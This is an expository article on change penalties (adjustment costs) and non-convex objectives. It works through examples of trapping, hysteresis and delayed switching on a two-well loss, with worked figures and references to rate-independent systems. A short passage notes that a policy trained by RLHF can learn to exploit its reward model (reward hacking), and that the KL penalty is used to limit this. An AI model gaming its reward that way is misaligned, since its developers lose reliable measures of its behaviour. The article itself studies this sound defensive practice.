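# Change penalties and non-convex objectives: trapping, hysteresis and delayed switching

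## What a change penalty is and why the shape of the objective matters

A change penalty is a term added to an agent's loss. It grows with the distance between the agent's new action and a reference point, called the anchor. An agent here is anything that chooses repeatedly to keep some number low, and that number is its loss, or objective. Examples of agents include a firm setting the size of its workforce, a controller driving a robot's joints, and an algorithm adjusting a language model. Economists call change penalties adjustment costs, and computer scientists call them switching costs.

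Some change penalties reflect real costs, such as the money spent on hiring and firing. Others are artificial terms that a designer adds to the objective to make the agent steadier. Both produce the same behaviour, but an agent that keeps a mediocre action may be right to do so if changing it has a real cost. If the penalty is artificial, the agent is losing performance, and the designer needs some other benefit to justify that loss.

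### The decision rule and its anchor

At each decision, numbered t, the agent picks

xₜ = argmin over x of [ fₜ(x) + P(x, zₜ) ]

where x runs over the available actions, fₜ(x) is the loss from action x under the conditions of time t, zₜ is the anchor, and P is the penalty, which is zero at the anchor and positive everywhere else. "Argmin" means the x that makes the bracket smallest. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning*, study this rule with the agent's last action as the anchor, and they let the agent see fₜ before it chooses. Chen, Goel and Wierman (2018), in *Smoothed Online Convex Optimization in High Dimensions via Online Balanced Descent*, make the same assumption and give the reason for it: it removes the losses that come from not knowing the current conditions, and leaves only those that come from tying each action to the one before.

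If the anchor is the agent's own last choice, zₜ = xₜ₋₁, the agent incurs the penalty once when it moves and can then hold the new position without further penalty. If the anchor is fixed, the agent incurs the penalty in every period it spends away from it. *Minimizing Volatility* (Jantschgi, Nax and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for a decision maker who must choose from a shifting interval of feasible actions. Picking the feasible action closest to the last one, as stock exchanges do when they set auction prices, minimises adjustment costs if the interval moves one for one with the previous choice. Picking the feasible action closest to a constant minimises variance.

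Language-model training often falls between the two. The anchor is usually a frozen copy of the model, but *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes replacing that copy with a more recent one late in training, so the anchor stays fixed for a long time and then changes abruptly.

### Four shapes of penalty

Write d for the distance between x and the anchor. Three of the common penalties depend on d alone:

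- fixed: K for any move at all, and nothing for staying
- linear: αd
- quadratic: (μ/2)d²

The fixed charge suits overheads that do not depend on the size of the change. Mhaisen and Iosifidis (2026), in *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs*, give activating a server and redeploying a machine-learning model as examples. The other two penalties are used in robot training. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) penalises the plain distance between successive action commands, while Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the squared distance.

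Suppose K = 2, α = 1 and μ = 1, so that a move of length 2 incurs a penalty of 2 under all three shapes. A move of length 0.1 then incurs a penalty of 2 under the fixed charge, 0.1 under the linear penalty and 0.005 under the quadratic one. The fixed charge discourages small corrections but does not grow with the length of the move. The quadratic penalty has little effect on small corrections and strongly discourages long jumps. If the anchor moves along with the agent, splitting the move of length 2 into two equal steps halves the total quadratic penalty to 1, leaves the linear total at 2 and doubles the fixed-charge total to 4.

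The fourth shape applies when the agent chooses a policy, a probability distribution π over possible responses y. The penalty is

β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where the sum runs over all responses, π_ref is the reference policy and β is the penalty strength. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the usual penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Near the reference it behaves like a quadratic: with two possible responses and β = 1, shifting one of them from 50% to 51% costs about 0.0002, and shifting it to 60% costs about 0.02, a hundred times as much for ten times the change. Far from the reference, what counts is how unlikely the reference policy made the response. Making a response certain costs 0.7 if its reference probability was one half and 6.9 if it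 was one in a thousand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the policy as having to pay for raising the probability of responses that the reference considered unlikely.

### Why designers add them

Wear is the plainest reason for a change penalty. Chen and colleagues point to data centres, where moving servers into and out of deep power-saving states wears them out. Kwak and Hwang (2026) warn in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* that rapidly oscillating commands can dramatically shorten the life of robot components. Noise is a related worry, since a controller that reacts to every fluctuation in its sensor readings will jitter. Ahn and colleagues found that penalising changes over time also made their controllers less sensitive to noisy observations, which earlier work had assumed would need a separate penalty.

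A designer may also distrust the objective. Developers of language models often train against a reward model, a network that imitates human judgements of quality and that a policy can learn to exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the KL penalty as a way to keep the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model is still accurate. The paper adds that the penalty slows training and that some recent developers have dropped it for tasks whose answers a fixed rule can check.

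The last reason for a change penalty is to limit disruption. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalises an agent for effects on its surroundings beyond its task, measured against a baseline such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A badly chosen baseline can give the agent a reason to interfere with changes it did not cause.

### Convex penalties and convex objectives

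A function is convex when a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss has no separate valleys, so an agent that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest value. Whether the penalty is convex is a separate question, and economists who write about "non-convex adjustment costs" mean the penalty, not the loss. The linear, quadratic and KL penalties are convex, but the fixed charge is not, because it jumps from 0 to K as soon as the agent moves.

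The penalty's shape alone can cause stickiness. *Kinked Adjustment Costs and Aggregate Dynamics* (Bertola and Caballero, 1990) models an agent that has a strictly concave payoff, the negative of a convex loss, and faces a fixed or proportional cost for each adjustment. The agent stays put for long stretches between moves, and its position depends on its history. The quadratic loss f(x) = (k/2)(x − θ)², where θ is the best action and k sets the steepness, shows why. An agent that weighs only the current period's loss stops α/k short of θ under a linear penalty with rate α. Under a fixed charge K, it stays where it is until its distance from θ exceeds √(2K/k).

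The quadratic penalty creates no such dead zone because its slope is zero at the anchor. Wherever the loss has a nonzero slope, a short downhill step of length ε reduces the loss by an amount proportional to ε and adds a penalty proportional to ε², so a short enough step always lowers the total. The agent can therefore come to rest only where the loss has zero slope, which in a bowl is only at the bottom.

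With a moving anchor, the agent's choice in the bowl works out as

xₜ = (kθ + μxₜ₋₁) / (k + μ)

so each decision multiplies the gap between action and optimum by μ/(k + μ). If μ is three times k, a quarter of the gap disappears each time and less than 6% of it remains after ten decisions. If θ keeps drifting by v per period, the agent trails it by a constant μv/k. Halve the speed of the drift and the lag halves too. When θ stops, the agent closes in on it. (With a fixed anchor z the agent goes straight to a compromise between z and θ and stays there, which is a permanent offset and has nothing to do with lag.)

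Some of this holds without convexity. In *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022) consider an agent that starts at its best action when conditions shift in favour of higher actions. They assume nothing about the curvature of the loss or the penalty, only that a longer move never incurs a smaller penalty than a shorter one in the same direction. The agent then has an optimal response that goes in the right direction and does not overshoot the new optimum. The curvature of the penalty affects how fast the agent moves, and the theorem does not establish whether it ever reaches the new optimum.

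Worst-case guarantees also depend heavily on convexity. The usual measure is the competitive ratio, which is the agent's total cost divided by the cost of the best sequence of actions chosen with full hindsight. Chen and colleagues report that for convex losses on a line, some algorithm keeps this ratio at or below two. For arbitrary losses over n separate actions, the worst-case ratio of every deterministic algorithm grows in proportion to n. These bounds are for adversarial sequences of losses, so they do not measure typical performance.

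### A loss with two wells

The simplest loss that shows the difficulty is

f(x) = (x² − 1)² − hx

The figures worked out from this function are original arithmetic, not published results. At h = 0, the function has two minima, at x = −1 and x = 1, each with a loss of 0. The region around each minimum is called a well. A barrier of worse actions separates the two wells. The loss there peaks at 1, when x = 0, so the barrier's height is 1.

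The parameter h is the tilt, and raising it favours the right-hand well. At h = 0.5, the bottom of the left well is at x = −0.93, where the loss is 0.48, and the bottom of the right well is at x = 1.06, where the loss is −0.51. An agent on the left would lower its loss by about 1.0 if it crossed, but it would first have to climb 0.55 to the top of the barrier. As h rises further, the bottom of the left well and the top of the barrier approach each other, and they meet at x = −1/√3, about −0.58, when h reaches 8/(3√3), about 1.54. The slope of the loss is 4x³ − 4x − h, and for negative x, 4x³ − 4x never exceeds 8/(3√3). For any larger h, the slope is therefore negative from the far left to the bottom of the right-hand well, and the left well no longer exists.

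Suppose h = 0.5 and an agent with a quadratic penalty and a moving anchor starts at −0.93. The argument that worked for this agent in the bowl fails here because the loss is flat at the bottom of the well. A short step gains nothing, and the step that would gain something is about 2 long, so it incurs a correspondingly large penalty.

Making the penalty strong enough to remove the barrier does not help. The loss curves downward most sharply at x = 0, where its second derivative is −4, so any μ above 4 makes the sum of loss and penalty convex. Each decision is then an easy problem with a single minimum at the agent's current position.

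### How far the agent looks

Whether the agent crosses depends partly on how it values time. A myopic agent weighs the penalty against the current period's gain, and a patient agent against the discounted stream of later gains. If each period counts for 90% of the one before, a lasting improvement of 1 per period is worth 10 to the patient agent and 1 to the myopic one. Dekel and colleagues compare a long-lived agent with a succession of short-lived ones and find that the short-lived agents adjust in the same direction but may do so more sluggishly.

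How widely the agent searches also matters. A global search compares all actions at each decision, while a local search only follows improvements from the current position. *"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes* (Attouch and Soubeyran, 2009) models an agent that explores a limited neighbourhood and moves only if the advantage, multiplied by the time it expects to benefit, covers enough of the cost of changing. Such an agent can settle at a point worse than any local optimum. Local search can also trap an agent without any penalty. At h = 0.5, an unpenalised agent that only goes downhill stays in the left well, while an unpenalised global searcher leaves it at once. Attributing a bad outcome to a penalty therefore requires comparing it with the outcome of the same search at zero penalty.

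Ordinary lag, as in the bowl, closes once conditions settle and shrinks towards zero as they change more slowly. Trapping means that the agent stays at an action because no alternative improves the loss by more than the penalty for reaching it. Unlike a lagging agent, a trapped agent has stopped moving towards a better action. Hysteresis is a dependence of the action on past conditions that persists however slowly conditions change. Delayed switching means that the agent moves to a different well only some time after that well has become the better one. Until then it stays in the old well, whereas a lagging agent would already be moving towards the new one.

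## Trapping: when the penalty outweighs a better option

### The condition for a trap

For an agent whose anchor is its own last action, an action x is a trap if

f(x) ≤ f(y) + P(y, x) for every available action y

where P(y, x) is the penalty for moving from x to y. Staying costs f(x), moving costs f(y) plus the penalty, and at a trap no move brings the total down. The lowest point of f passes this test under any penalty, so trapping does harm only where a better action exists and the penalty for reaching it is at least as large as the improvement. Strengthening the penalty raises the right-hand side and leaves the left-hand side alone. Existing traps therefore remain traps, and other actions may join them.

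The same inequality appears in variational rationality, the economist Antoine Soubeyran's theory of why people and organisations keep or change their habits. *A proximal point algorithm with generalized proximal distances to BEPs* (Bento, Cruz Neto and colleagues, 2019) defines a change as worthwhile if the motivation for it is at least ξ times the resistance to it. A "stationary trap" is an action from which no change is worthwhile. If motivation is the improvement in the loss, resistance is the penalty and ξ = 1, this is the condition above with ties excluded. A "variational trap" must also lie at the end of a path of worthwhile changes from the agent's starting point. *Generalized Inexact Proximal Algorithms* (Bento and Soubeyran, 2018) describes such traps as "easy enough to reach" and "difficult enough to leave".

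The two-well loss f(x) = (x² − 1)² − hx shows why reachability matters. (All figures for this loss are again original arithmetic.) Take h = 0.5 and a linear penalty of α = 2 per unit of distance. The action x = 0, close to the top of the barrier, is then a stationary trap, because no move from it reduces the loss by more than about 1.6 per unit of distance. But only an agent that starts at x = 0 gets stuck there. An agent that starts at the bottom of the left well will never move to x = 0, because the move would increase its loss and also incur the penalty.

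Mathematicians who study materials use the inequality too. Some materials crack or deform in a way that depends on the order of the loads on them but not on how fast the loads change. Minotti (2018), in *Visco-Energetic solutions to one-dimensional rate-independent problems*, requires the state u of such a material to satisfy, except at the moments when it jumps,

E(t, u) ≤ E(t, v) + Ψ(v − u) + δ(u, v) for every state v

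Here E is the energy at time t, Ψ is a linear penalty and δ is a correction, typically the quadratic (μ/2)(v − u)². The energy corresponds to the loss, and a stable state corresponds to a trap. Minotti's standard example has the energy (u² − 1)² − ℓ(t)u, which is the two-well loss with the load ℓ in place of the tilt h.

### One decision or many

Whether an agent falls into a trap at once or approaches it gradually depends on the triangle inequality, the requirement that going directly from z to y never costs more than going from z to x and then from x to y. Fixed and linear penalties satisfy it. Suppose that x minimises f(x) + P(x, z). Then for any other action y,

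f(x) + P(x, z) ≤ f(y) + P(y, z) ≤ f(y) + P(y, x) + P(x, z)

and cancelling P(x, z) from both ends leaves the trap condition for x. A global searcher under a fixed or linear penalty therefore lands in a trap at every decision, and it moves again only if conditions change.

Quadratic penalties break the triangle inequality, because two short steps incur a smaller total penalty than one long one. Minotti and Savaré (2017), in *Viscous corrections of the Time Incremental Minimization Scheme and Visco-Energetic Solutions*, point out that a state chosen under a quadratic correction may therefore fail the stability condition when it is chosen. The agent in a bowl, for example, closes part of the gap to the optimum, finds that another step is now worth taking, and continues.

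Under a linear penalty, every unit of distance an agent moves must lower the loss by at least α, so the total length of a chain of worthwhile moves is at most the difference between the starting loss and the lowest loss, divided by α. At h = 0.5 and α = 1, an agent at the bottom of the left well can travel at most 1.0, so it cannot reach the other bottom, which is 2.0 away. Attouch and Soubeyran link this kind of behaviour to Ekeland's variational principle, a theorem which implies that, for any continuous loss with a lower bound and any α above zero, an agent can reach some trap through worthwhile moves from every starting point.

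### How large a gap frees a myopic agent

Let two wells have their bottoms a distance d apart, and let the better one be lower by Δ. For a myopic agent with global search, a move from bottom to bottom pays if

- Δ > K under a fixed charge
- Δ > αd under a linear penalty
- Δ > μd²/2 under a quadratic penalty

None of these depends on the height of the barrier, because an agent that compares all actions can switch directly across it without incurring the losses in between.

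For the linear and quadratic penalties, the conditions are sufficient for leaving but not quite necessary, because the agent can stop short of the bottom of the other well and incur a smaller penalty. With μ = 1 and h = 0.87, moving from the bottom of the left well to the bottom of the right one gains 1.72 but incurs a penalty of 1.92. Stopping 0.23 short of that point gains 1.50 and incurs a penalty of 1.50, so the agent is already at the threshold for leaving. The exact test is the trap condition, which covers every destination.

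The three penalties have similar effects when they are weak but very different effects when they are strong. Suppose a myopic agent with global search starts at x = −1 with h = 0, and the tilt then rises slowly. The table shows the tilt at which the agent leaves the left-hand side. Within each pair of columns, all three penalties are equal for a move of length 2.

| Penalty | Strength at a charge of 1 | Leaves at h = | Strength at a charge of 8 | Leaves at h = |
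|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | K = 1 | 0.49 | K = 8 | 3.7 |
| Linear | α = 0.5 | 0.50 | α = 4 | 4.0 |
| Quadratic | μ = 0.5 | 0.47 | μ = 4 | 1.54 |

Once the left well disappears, at h = 1.54, an agent with a quadratic penalty starts to move however large μ is, because the penalty on a very short step is smaller than the gain. The other two penalties can keep the agent in place even where there is no well. At h = 3 and α = 4, the agent stays on a slope because no destination improves the objective by as much as 4 per unit of distance.

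Mordukhovich and Soubeyran (2018), in *Variational Analysis and Variational Rationality in Behavioral Sciences*, distinguish global traps from local ones, where staying only has to be better than moving to any other point in some neighbourhood. They model an agent that knows its payoff at its current position but must estimate it elsewhere. If even an optimistic estimate of the gain from moving is smaller than the penalty, the agent has good reason to stay. With a smooth loss, an action can be a local trap only if the slope of the loss there is no steeper than α under a linear penalty, or zero under a quadratic one.

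An action can pass the local test even if a distant action is worth switching to. At h = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the bottom of the left well is a local trap. A local searcher stays there, but a global searcher leaves because moving to the far well improves the objective by about 0.5 per unit of distance, which is more than α.

The thresholds also depend on how much of the cost of changing the agent counts. Attouch and Soubeyran treat 1 − ξ as the share the agent disregards, so an agent with ξ = 0.5 counts half the cost and leaves for half the gap it would need if it counted the full cost. Costs can also differ by direction. Bento and Soubeyran describe an entrepreneur who pays one amount to hire a worker and another to fire one. If hiring costs 3 per worker and firing costs 1, a firm will not grow from ten employees to twenty for a gain of 25, because growing costs 30, but it would shrink from twenty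 to ten for the same gain, because shrinking costs only 10.

### The quadratic penalty in the two-well loss

The release tilt under a quadratic penalty has an exact formula. Let u be the bottom of the left well, where the slope is zero, so that h = 4u³ − 4u. For a move of length s to the right, expanding f around u gives

f(u + s) − f(u) = s²(s² + 4us + 6u² − 2)

Adding the penalty (μ/2)s² gives the full change in the agent's total:

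s²(s² + 4us + 6u² − 2 + μ/2)

The move is worthwhile if the expression in brackets is negative. The expression is quadratic in s, so it takes negative values only if its discriminant is positive, which simplifies to u² < 1 − μ/4. When u² equals 1 − μ/4, the expression becomes (s + 2u)². The move s = −2u, which takes the agent from u to its mirror image −u on the other side of the barrier, then leaves the agent neither better nor worse off, and every other move leaves it worse off.

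As the tilt rises slowly, the agent stays at the bottom of the left well while that bottom shifts to the right, from −1 towards −0.58. Eventually u² falls to 1 − μ/4. Substituting this value of u into h = 4u³ − 4u gives the tilt at which the agent jumps:

h = μ√(1 − μ/4)

The formula holds for μ up to 8/3. Above that, it would require u² to be below 1/3, but the left well disappears when u² reaches 1/3. The agent therefore leaves at h = 8/(3√3), about 1.54, for every larger μ. Any downhill search would leave at the same tilt.

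| μ | Tilt at the jump | Position before | Position after | Penalty for the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| 8/3 | 1.54 | −0.58 | 0.58 | 1.78 |

An unpenalised global searcher would change wells as soon as h rose above 0. The penalised agent jumps to a point short of the bottom of the right-hand well and covers the remaining distance in later decisions. At μ = 1, for example, it lands at 0.87 and then moves to 1.09.

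The formula also gives the penalty needed to trap the agent at a given tilt. At h = 0.5, the agent is trapped at the bottom of the left well if μ is above 0.54. That penalty would be weak on a bowl with the same curvature as the bottom of this well (a second derivative of about 6.4), where the agent would cover more than nine tenths of the gap to the optimum in a single decision. A designer who tuned μ by watching how quickly the agent follows small changes would therefore see no sign of the trapping.

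### Strong penalties make global search local

Minotti puts this calculation in a general setting, where a linear penalty α always applies, the load rises steadily, and a quadratic correction of strength μ may be added. He finds three regimes for the energy (u² − 1)².

With no correction (μ = 0), the system follows what physicists call the Maxwell rule and jumps early, as soon as crossing would reduce the loss by at least the linear penalty. In the two-well loss, the jump happens at h = α.

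A weak correction delays the jump, though the system still leaves before its well disappears. Minotti gives the timing as a modified Maxwell rule, which can be read from a plot of W′, the slope of the energy without the load. A straight line with slope −μ passes through the system's current position on that curve, and the system can jump when the line and the curve enclose equal areas above and below the line. For the two-well loss, the rule gives h = α + μ√(1 − μ/4), which is the formula above plus the linear penalty α.

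Under a strong correction, the system follows a delay rule and jumps as late as possible, when its well disappears. In the two-well loss, this happens at h = α + 1.54. Minotti gives μ ≥ −min W″ as a sufficient condition for the delay rule, where W″ is the second derivative of the energy. For (u² − 1)², this means μ ≥ 4.

With α = 0.5, the jump in the three regimes occurs at 0.5 for μ = 0, 1.37 for μ = 1 and 2.04 for μ = 4. Setting α to zero gives the purely quadratic case in the table. Minotti's theorems do not cover that case, and Minotti and Savaré call it the hardest for a general theory, because without a linear penalty there is no simple bound on the total distance travelled. In one dimension, however, the direct calculation is enough.

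For an agent that follows a slowly rising tilt, the calculation gives a threshold of 8/3, which is lower than 4. Between 8/3 and 4, the agent already behaves as if it could only search locally, even though the sum of loss and penalty may still have two minima. At μ = 4, the sum is convex for every starting position, so if no small step away from the current action lowers it, no large step does either.

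A strong quadratic penalty therefore removes most of the benefit of giving an agent a good global optimiser. The agent still examines the far well at every decision, but rejects it until the near well no longer exists.

A strong penalty is tempting for practical reasons because it can make the problem at each step convex, and Minotti and Savaré note that convexity can greatly help in computing the solution. The optimiser then converges reliably at every step to the global minimum of loss plus penalty. This can look reassuring even though the loss alone may be far above its own minimum.

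Rossi and Savaré (2017), in *From Visco-Energetic to Energetic and Balanced Viscosity solutions of rate-independent systems*, prove the limits at both ends of this range for a much wider class of systems. As μ goes to zero, the solutions converge to those of unrestricted global search under the linear charge. As μ goes to infinity, they converge to those of a system that moves continuously with a vanishing amount of friction and responds only to its local surroundings. Minotti also shows that the set of stable states grows with the correction but only includes states that are locally stable under the linear charge alone. A quadratic penalty can therefore keep an agent from reaching a better option beyond a barrier, but it cannot trap the agent at a point where small moves already gain more than the linear charge.

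### Deciding more often

A designer may penalise speed instead of distance. Suppose that the agent decides once every τ units of time and incurs a penalty at the rate (a/2) × speed², where a is its inertia. Covering a distance s in one period takes a speed of s/τ, and the penalty over the whole period is

(a/2)(s/τ)² × τ = (a/(2τ))s²

This is a quadratic penalty with μ = a/τ, so halving the time between decisions doubles μ. Minotti and Savaré define their μ as the same kind of ratio, viscosity divided by the time step.

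With the two-well loss and inertia fixed at a = 0.5, an agent that decides once per unit of time leaves the left well at h = 0.47. It leaves at h = 0.87 if it decides twice per unit of time, and at h = 1.41 if it decides four times. At six or more decisions, it stays until the well disappears at h = 1.54. Raising the decision rate makes the agent more responsive within a well but less able to change wells.

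The calculation assumes that the agent weighs the penalty against the full value of the loss at each decision. If it counts the loss only over one period, the gain shrinks with τ and the effective μ is a/τ², so frequent decisions trap it even sooner. If the designer instead fixes the penalty on distance, neither μ nor the tilt at which the agent jumps depends on the decision rate.

Frequent decisions can also trap an agent with a linear penalty. In Attouch and Soubeyran's model, the agent multiplies an improvement by how long it expects to benefit from it. If the agent looks ahead only to its next decision, that time is the length of the period, so halving the period doubles the improvement needed to justify a change.

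Small irregularities in the loss can be enough to trap an agent. In *Minimising movements for oscillating energies*, Ansini, Braides and Zimmer (2016) study repeated steps on a convex function with fine ripples added, under a quadratic change penalty. The outcome depends on the ratio of the ripple width to the time step. When that ratio is finite and positive, they prove that an agent starting below a pinning threshold never moves, while one starting above it moves at a speed they can calculate.

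A rough calculation shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose the ripples are a distance λ apart and the underlying bowl has slope g. Moving down by one ripple improves the objective by gλ and incurs a penalty of μλ²/2, so the agent stays put wherever g is below about μλ/2, provided that the ripples are steep enough there to form wells. On the bowl x²/2, where the slope equals the distance from the bottom, ripples 0.1 apart and μ = 10 would stop the agent about half a unit from the bottom.

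### Whether a patient agent would escape

All these thresholds apply to a myopic agent. One might object that a patient agent would cross, because it would also count the later gains.

Under a fixed or linear penalty, patience increases the gain from switching. With discount factor γ, a lasting improvement of Δ per period is worth Δ/(1 − γ), and the agent switches if this exceeds the penalty, K or αd. At γ = 0.95, it needs only one twentieth of the improvement that a myopic agent does. It switches in one jump, because splitting the move saves nothing.

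Under a quadratic penalty a patient agent has a further advantage: it can cross in several short steps, accepting a higher loss on the way. Each of n equal steps has length d/n, so the penalties add up to μd²/(2n). If b is the average excess loss along the route, compared with staying, the time spent on the barrier costs about nb. The total is

μd²/(2n) + nb

More steps reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest at n = d√(μ/(2b)), where it is d√(2μb). This minimum now grows with the square root of μ, so quadrupling μ only doubles it. The barrier made no difference to an agent that jumps, but here it adds to the total through b.

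Take μ = 8 in the two-well loss. The wells are about 2 apart, and (x² − 1)² averages 8/15 between them. Crossing in one jump adds 16 to the total loss. The formula gives a minimum of 5.8 at about five and a half steps, and crossing in five or six whole steps adds 5.9. Suppose the right well is better by 0.4 per period, which corresponds to h = 0.2. A myopic agent is then far inside the trapping range. A patient agent with γ = 0.95 values the improvement at 8 and should cross. At γ = 0.9 the improvement is worth only 4, so staying is better.

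These figures ignore that the agent also discounts the costs of crossing and that the improvement begins only when the agent arrives. A period-by-period calculation for five equal steps, including both details and the tilt, leads to the same conclusion. Crossing yields a net gain of 1.9 at γ = 0.95 and a net loss of 1.6 at γ = 0.9, and it breaks even near γ = 0.93.

The objection therefore holds for many traps but not for trapping in general. Grüne and Krügel (2021), in *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control*, study agents that minimise discounted costs over time. They note that, because of discounting and the cost of the transition, staying at a local equilibrium can be better than moving to the lower-cost global one, and they derive conditions on the discount factor under which optimal behaviour converges to the local equilibrium.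 Staying is then not a mistake under the agent's own objective, nor by anyone else's standard if the penalty represents a real expense.

A patient agent also needs more information than a myopic one. It has to know that the far well exists, which a local searcher does not, however much it values the future. It also has to know that the improvement will last. In the example with γ = 0.95, the right well must keep its advantage for about 25 periods after the agent arrives for the gains to offset the losses from crossing.

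With a fixed anchor, patience does not help, because the agent incurs the penalty in every period it spends in the better well. Discounting then scales the improvement and the penalty by the same factor, so an agent that expects to stay there indefinitely compares Δ with μd²/2, just as a myopic one does.

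## Hysteresis: when the same conditions produce different actions

A trap keeps an agent in the worse of two wells, but which well the agent occupies depends on where it has been. Two agents with different histories can therefore act differently under identical conditions for as long as those conditions last. This is hysteresis if the difference persists however slowly the conditions change.

### Two agents with the same present and different pasts

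The simplest test compares two agents that have the same objective now but had different objectives in the past. Both agents are myopic and search globally, with the two-well loss f(x) = (x² − 1)² − hx, a linear penalty of α = 0.5 and a moving anchor. (Figures for this loss are again original calculations.) The tilt h rises slowly from −3 to 0.3 for agent A and falls slowly from 3 to 0.3 for agent B, then stays at 0.3 for both.

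Agent A comes to rest at x = −1.02 with a loss of 0.31, and agent B at x = 1.09 with a loss of −0.29. Moving to B's position would lower A's loss by 0.60 but incur a penalty of 1.06. Both agents stay where they are for as long as the tilt remains at 0.3.

The past affects this decision only through the anchor. If a designer gave both agents the same fixed anchor, they would face the same sum of loss and penalty and, with global search, would choose the same action.

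Lag also makes the action depend on the past, so the second step of the test is to repeat the experiment more slowly. Suppose a bowl has steepness k = 1 and the penalty is quadratic with μ = 3. If the optimum moves by 0.1 per decision, an agent moving up and an agent moving down are 0.6 apart under the same conditions. At 0.01 per decision, they are 0.06 apart. Under a linear penalty of α = 0.5 on the same bowl, they are 1.0 apart at either speed.

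The materials described earlier behave in the second way. Mielke, Rossi and Savaré (2009), in *BV solutions and viscosity approximations of rate-independent systems*, call such systems rate-independent because rescaling time leaves their response unchanged. Systems that do depend on rate can also show hysteresis. An agent with both a linear and a quadratic penalty shows a wider gap when conditions change quickly, but some gap remains however slowly they change.

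A loss with several optima does not by itself produce hysteresis. With no change penalty, a global searcher with the two-well loss moves to the right-hand well when h rises above 0 and back to the left-hand well when h falls below 0. Its action depends only on the current tilt h, except at h = 0, where the two wells tie.

Hysteresis also differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose two agents are taking the same action, but one incurred a penalty of 10 to switch to it and the other started there. Under the decision rule, both do the same thing next, because the rule counts only the penalty for the next move. An agent that commits the fallacy would keep the action longer if it had incurred a larger penalty to reach it.

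### How wide the loop is

If there is hysteresis, the plot of action against tilt forms a loop as the tilt rises and then falls. For two wells, the loop's width is the difference between the tilt at which the agent crosses to the right and the tilt at which it crosses back. A bowl has no crossing, so the loop's width is how far the tilt must fall from its peak before the agent starts to move back.

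A linear penalty on a bowl-shaped loss creates a band of inaction, where the agent stays put as long as the slope of the loss at its position is between −α and α. As the tilt h rises, the agent moves just enough to keep the slope at −α. When h starts to fall, the agent stays put until the slope reaches α. Lowering h raises the slope by the same amount, so h must fall by 2α before the agent moves back.

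For the two-well loss, the widths follow from Minotti's rules for when such a system jumps under a rising load and from the symmetry of the wells. The table applies to myopic agents with a moving anchor when the tilt changes very slowly.

| Objective | Penalty | Search | Loop width | Width at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | quadratic | either | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | linear | either | 2α | 1.00 |
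| Two wells | none | global | 0 | 0 |
| Two wells | none | local | 2 × 1.54 | 3.08 |
| Two wells | linear | global | 2α | 1.00 |
| Two wells | linear | local | 2(α + 1.54) | 4.08 |

With a linear penalty and global search, the hysteresis loop is as wide for two wells as for a bowl, but the second well turns part of the movement into a jump. With local search, the loop's width is the sum of contributions from the penalty and the barrier. At α = 0.5, the width is 4.08, and about three quarters of it would remain without the penalty.

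For a quadratic penalty on two wells, which the table omits, the hysteresis loop's width is twice the release tilt derived earlier for this case. Under global search, the width therefore grows from 0 to 3.08 as μ rises from 0 to 8/3.

If the penalty differs by direction, as in the hiring example and in the formulation of Minotti and Savaré, the loop's width under global search is the sum of the two rates. With a rate of 3 for moving right and 1 for moving left, the loop has width 4 and runs from h = −1 to h = 3, so the agent spends more of the cycle on the left.

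Suppose α = 0.5 and the tilt h rises from −3 to 3, then falls back to −3. The global searcher jumps from −1 to 1 at h = 0.5 and drifts to 1.23 by h = 3. As h falls, it stays at 1.23 until h = 2, then moves slowly left until it jumps from 1 to −1 at h = −0.5. The local searcher jumps from −0.58 to 1.15 at h = 2.04 and jumps back at h = −2.04.

If the tilt moved only between −1.5 and 1.5, the global searcher would change wells twice per cycle, while the local searcher would stay in the well it started in. A test over too narrow a range can therefore miss the crossing and make it seem that the agent has only one well.

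Finding the source of hysteresis in an actual agent takes three sweeps. The first must cover a range wide enough for the agent to switch in both directions. Repeating it at lower speed shows how much of the gap is lag, and repeating it at zero penalty shows how much comes from local search. Only the part of the gap that remains at low speed and disappears at zero penalty is hysteresis due to the penalty.

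### Jumping early or jumping late

The last two rows of the table differ only in how the agent searches. Mathematicians who study rate-independent systems disagree about which search method better describes a physical material, such as a metal that changes its crystal structure under load.

The disagreement arises because the basic law of motion is incomplete. While the system moves smoothly to the right, the slope of the loss at its position equals −α, so the pull of the load offsets the friction. For a convex energy, this determines the motion. With two wells, the system eventually reaches a point where no nearby position satisfies the law, and it has to jump. *Two-speed solutions to non-convex rate-independent systems* (Rindler, Schwarzacher and Velázquez, 2019) calls the law "under-specified" for this reason. The motion during a jump depends on small speed-dependent forces that the law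 leaves out.

One way to complete the law is to require that the trap condition, which covers every other state however distant, hold at all times and that energy balance. The energy balance implies that the energy lost in a jump equals the linear penalty for it. A solution that meets both requirements is called an energetic solution. In the two-well loss at α = 0.5, the energetic solution jumps at h = 0.5, where the loss falls by 1.0 and the penalty for a move of length 2 is also 1.0.

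Critics object that this jump comes too early. As Rossi and Savaré summarise the objection, the system may have to switch at once to a very distant configuration to avoid violating the global condition, although nothing in its surroundings pushes it there. A lower state on the far side of a barrier exerts no force on a piece of metal at the bottom of the left well.

The alternative, a balanced viscosity solution, requires only local stability, meaning that the slope at the system's position is no steeper than α. It defines what happens at a jump by adding a small amount of friction that grows with speed, then letting that friction shrink to zero. The system then follows the delay rule described earlier and jumps only when its well disappears.

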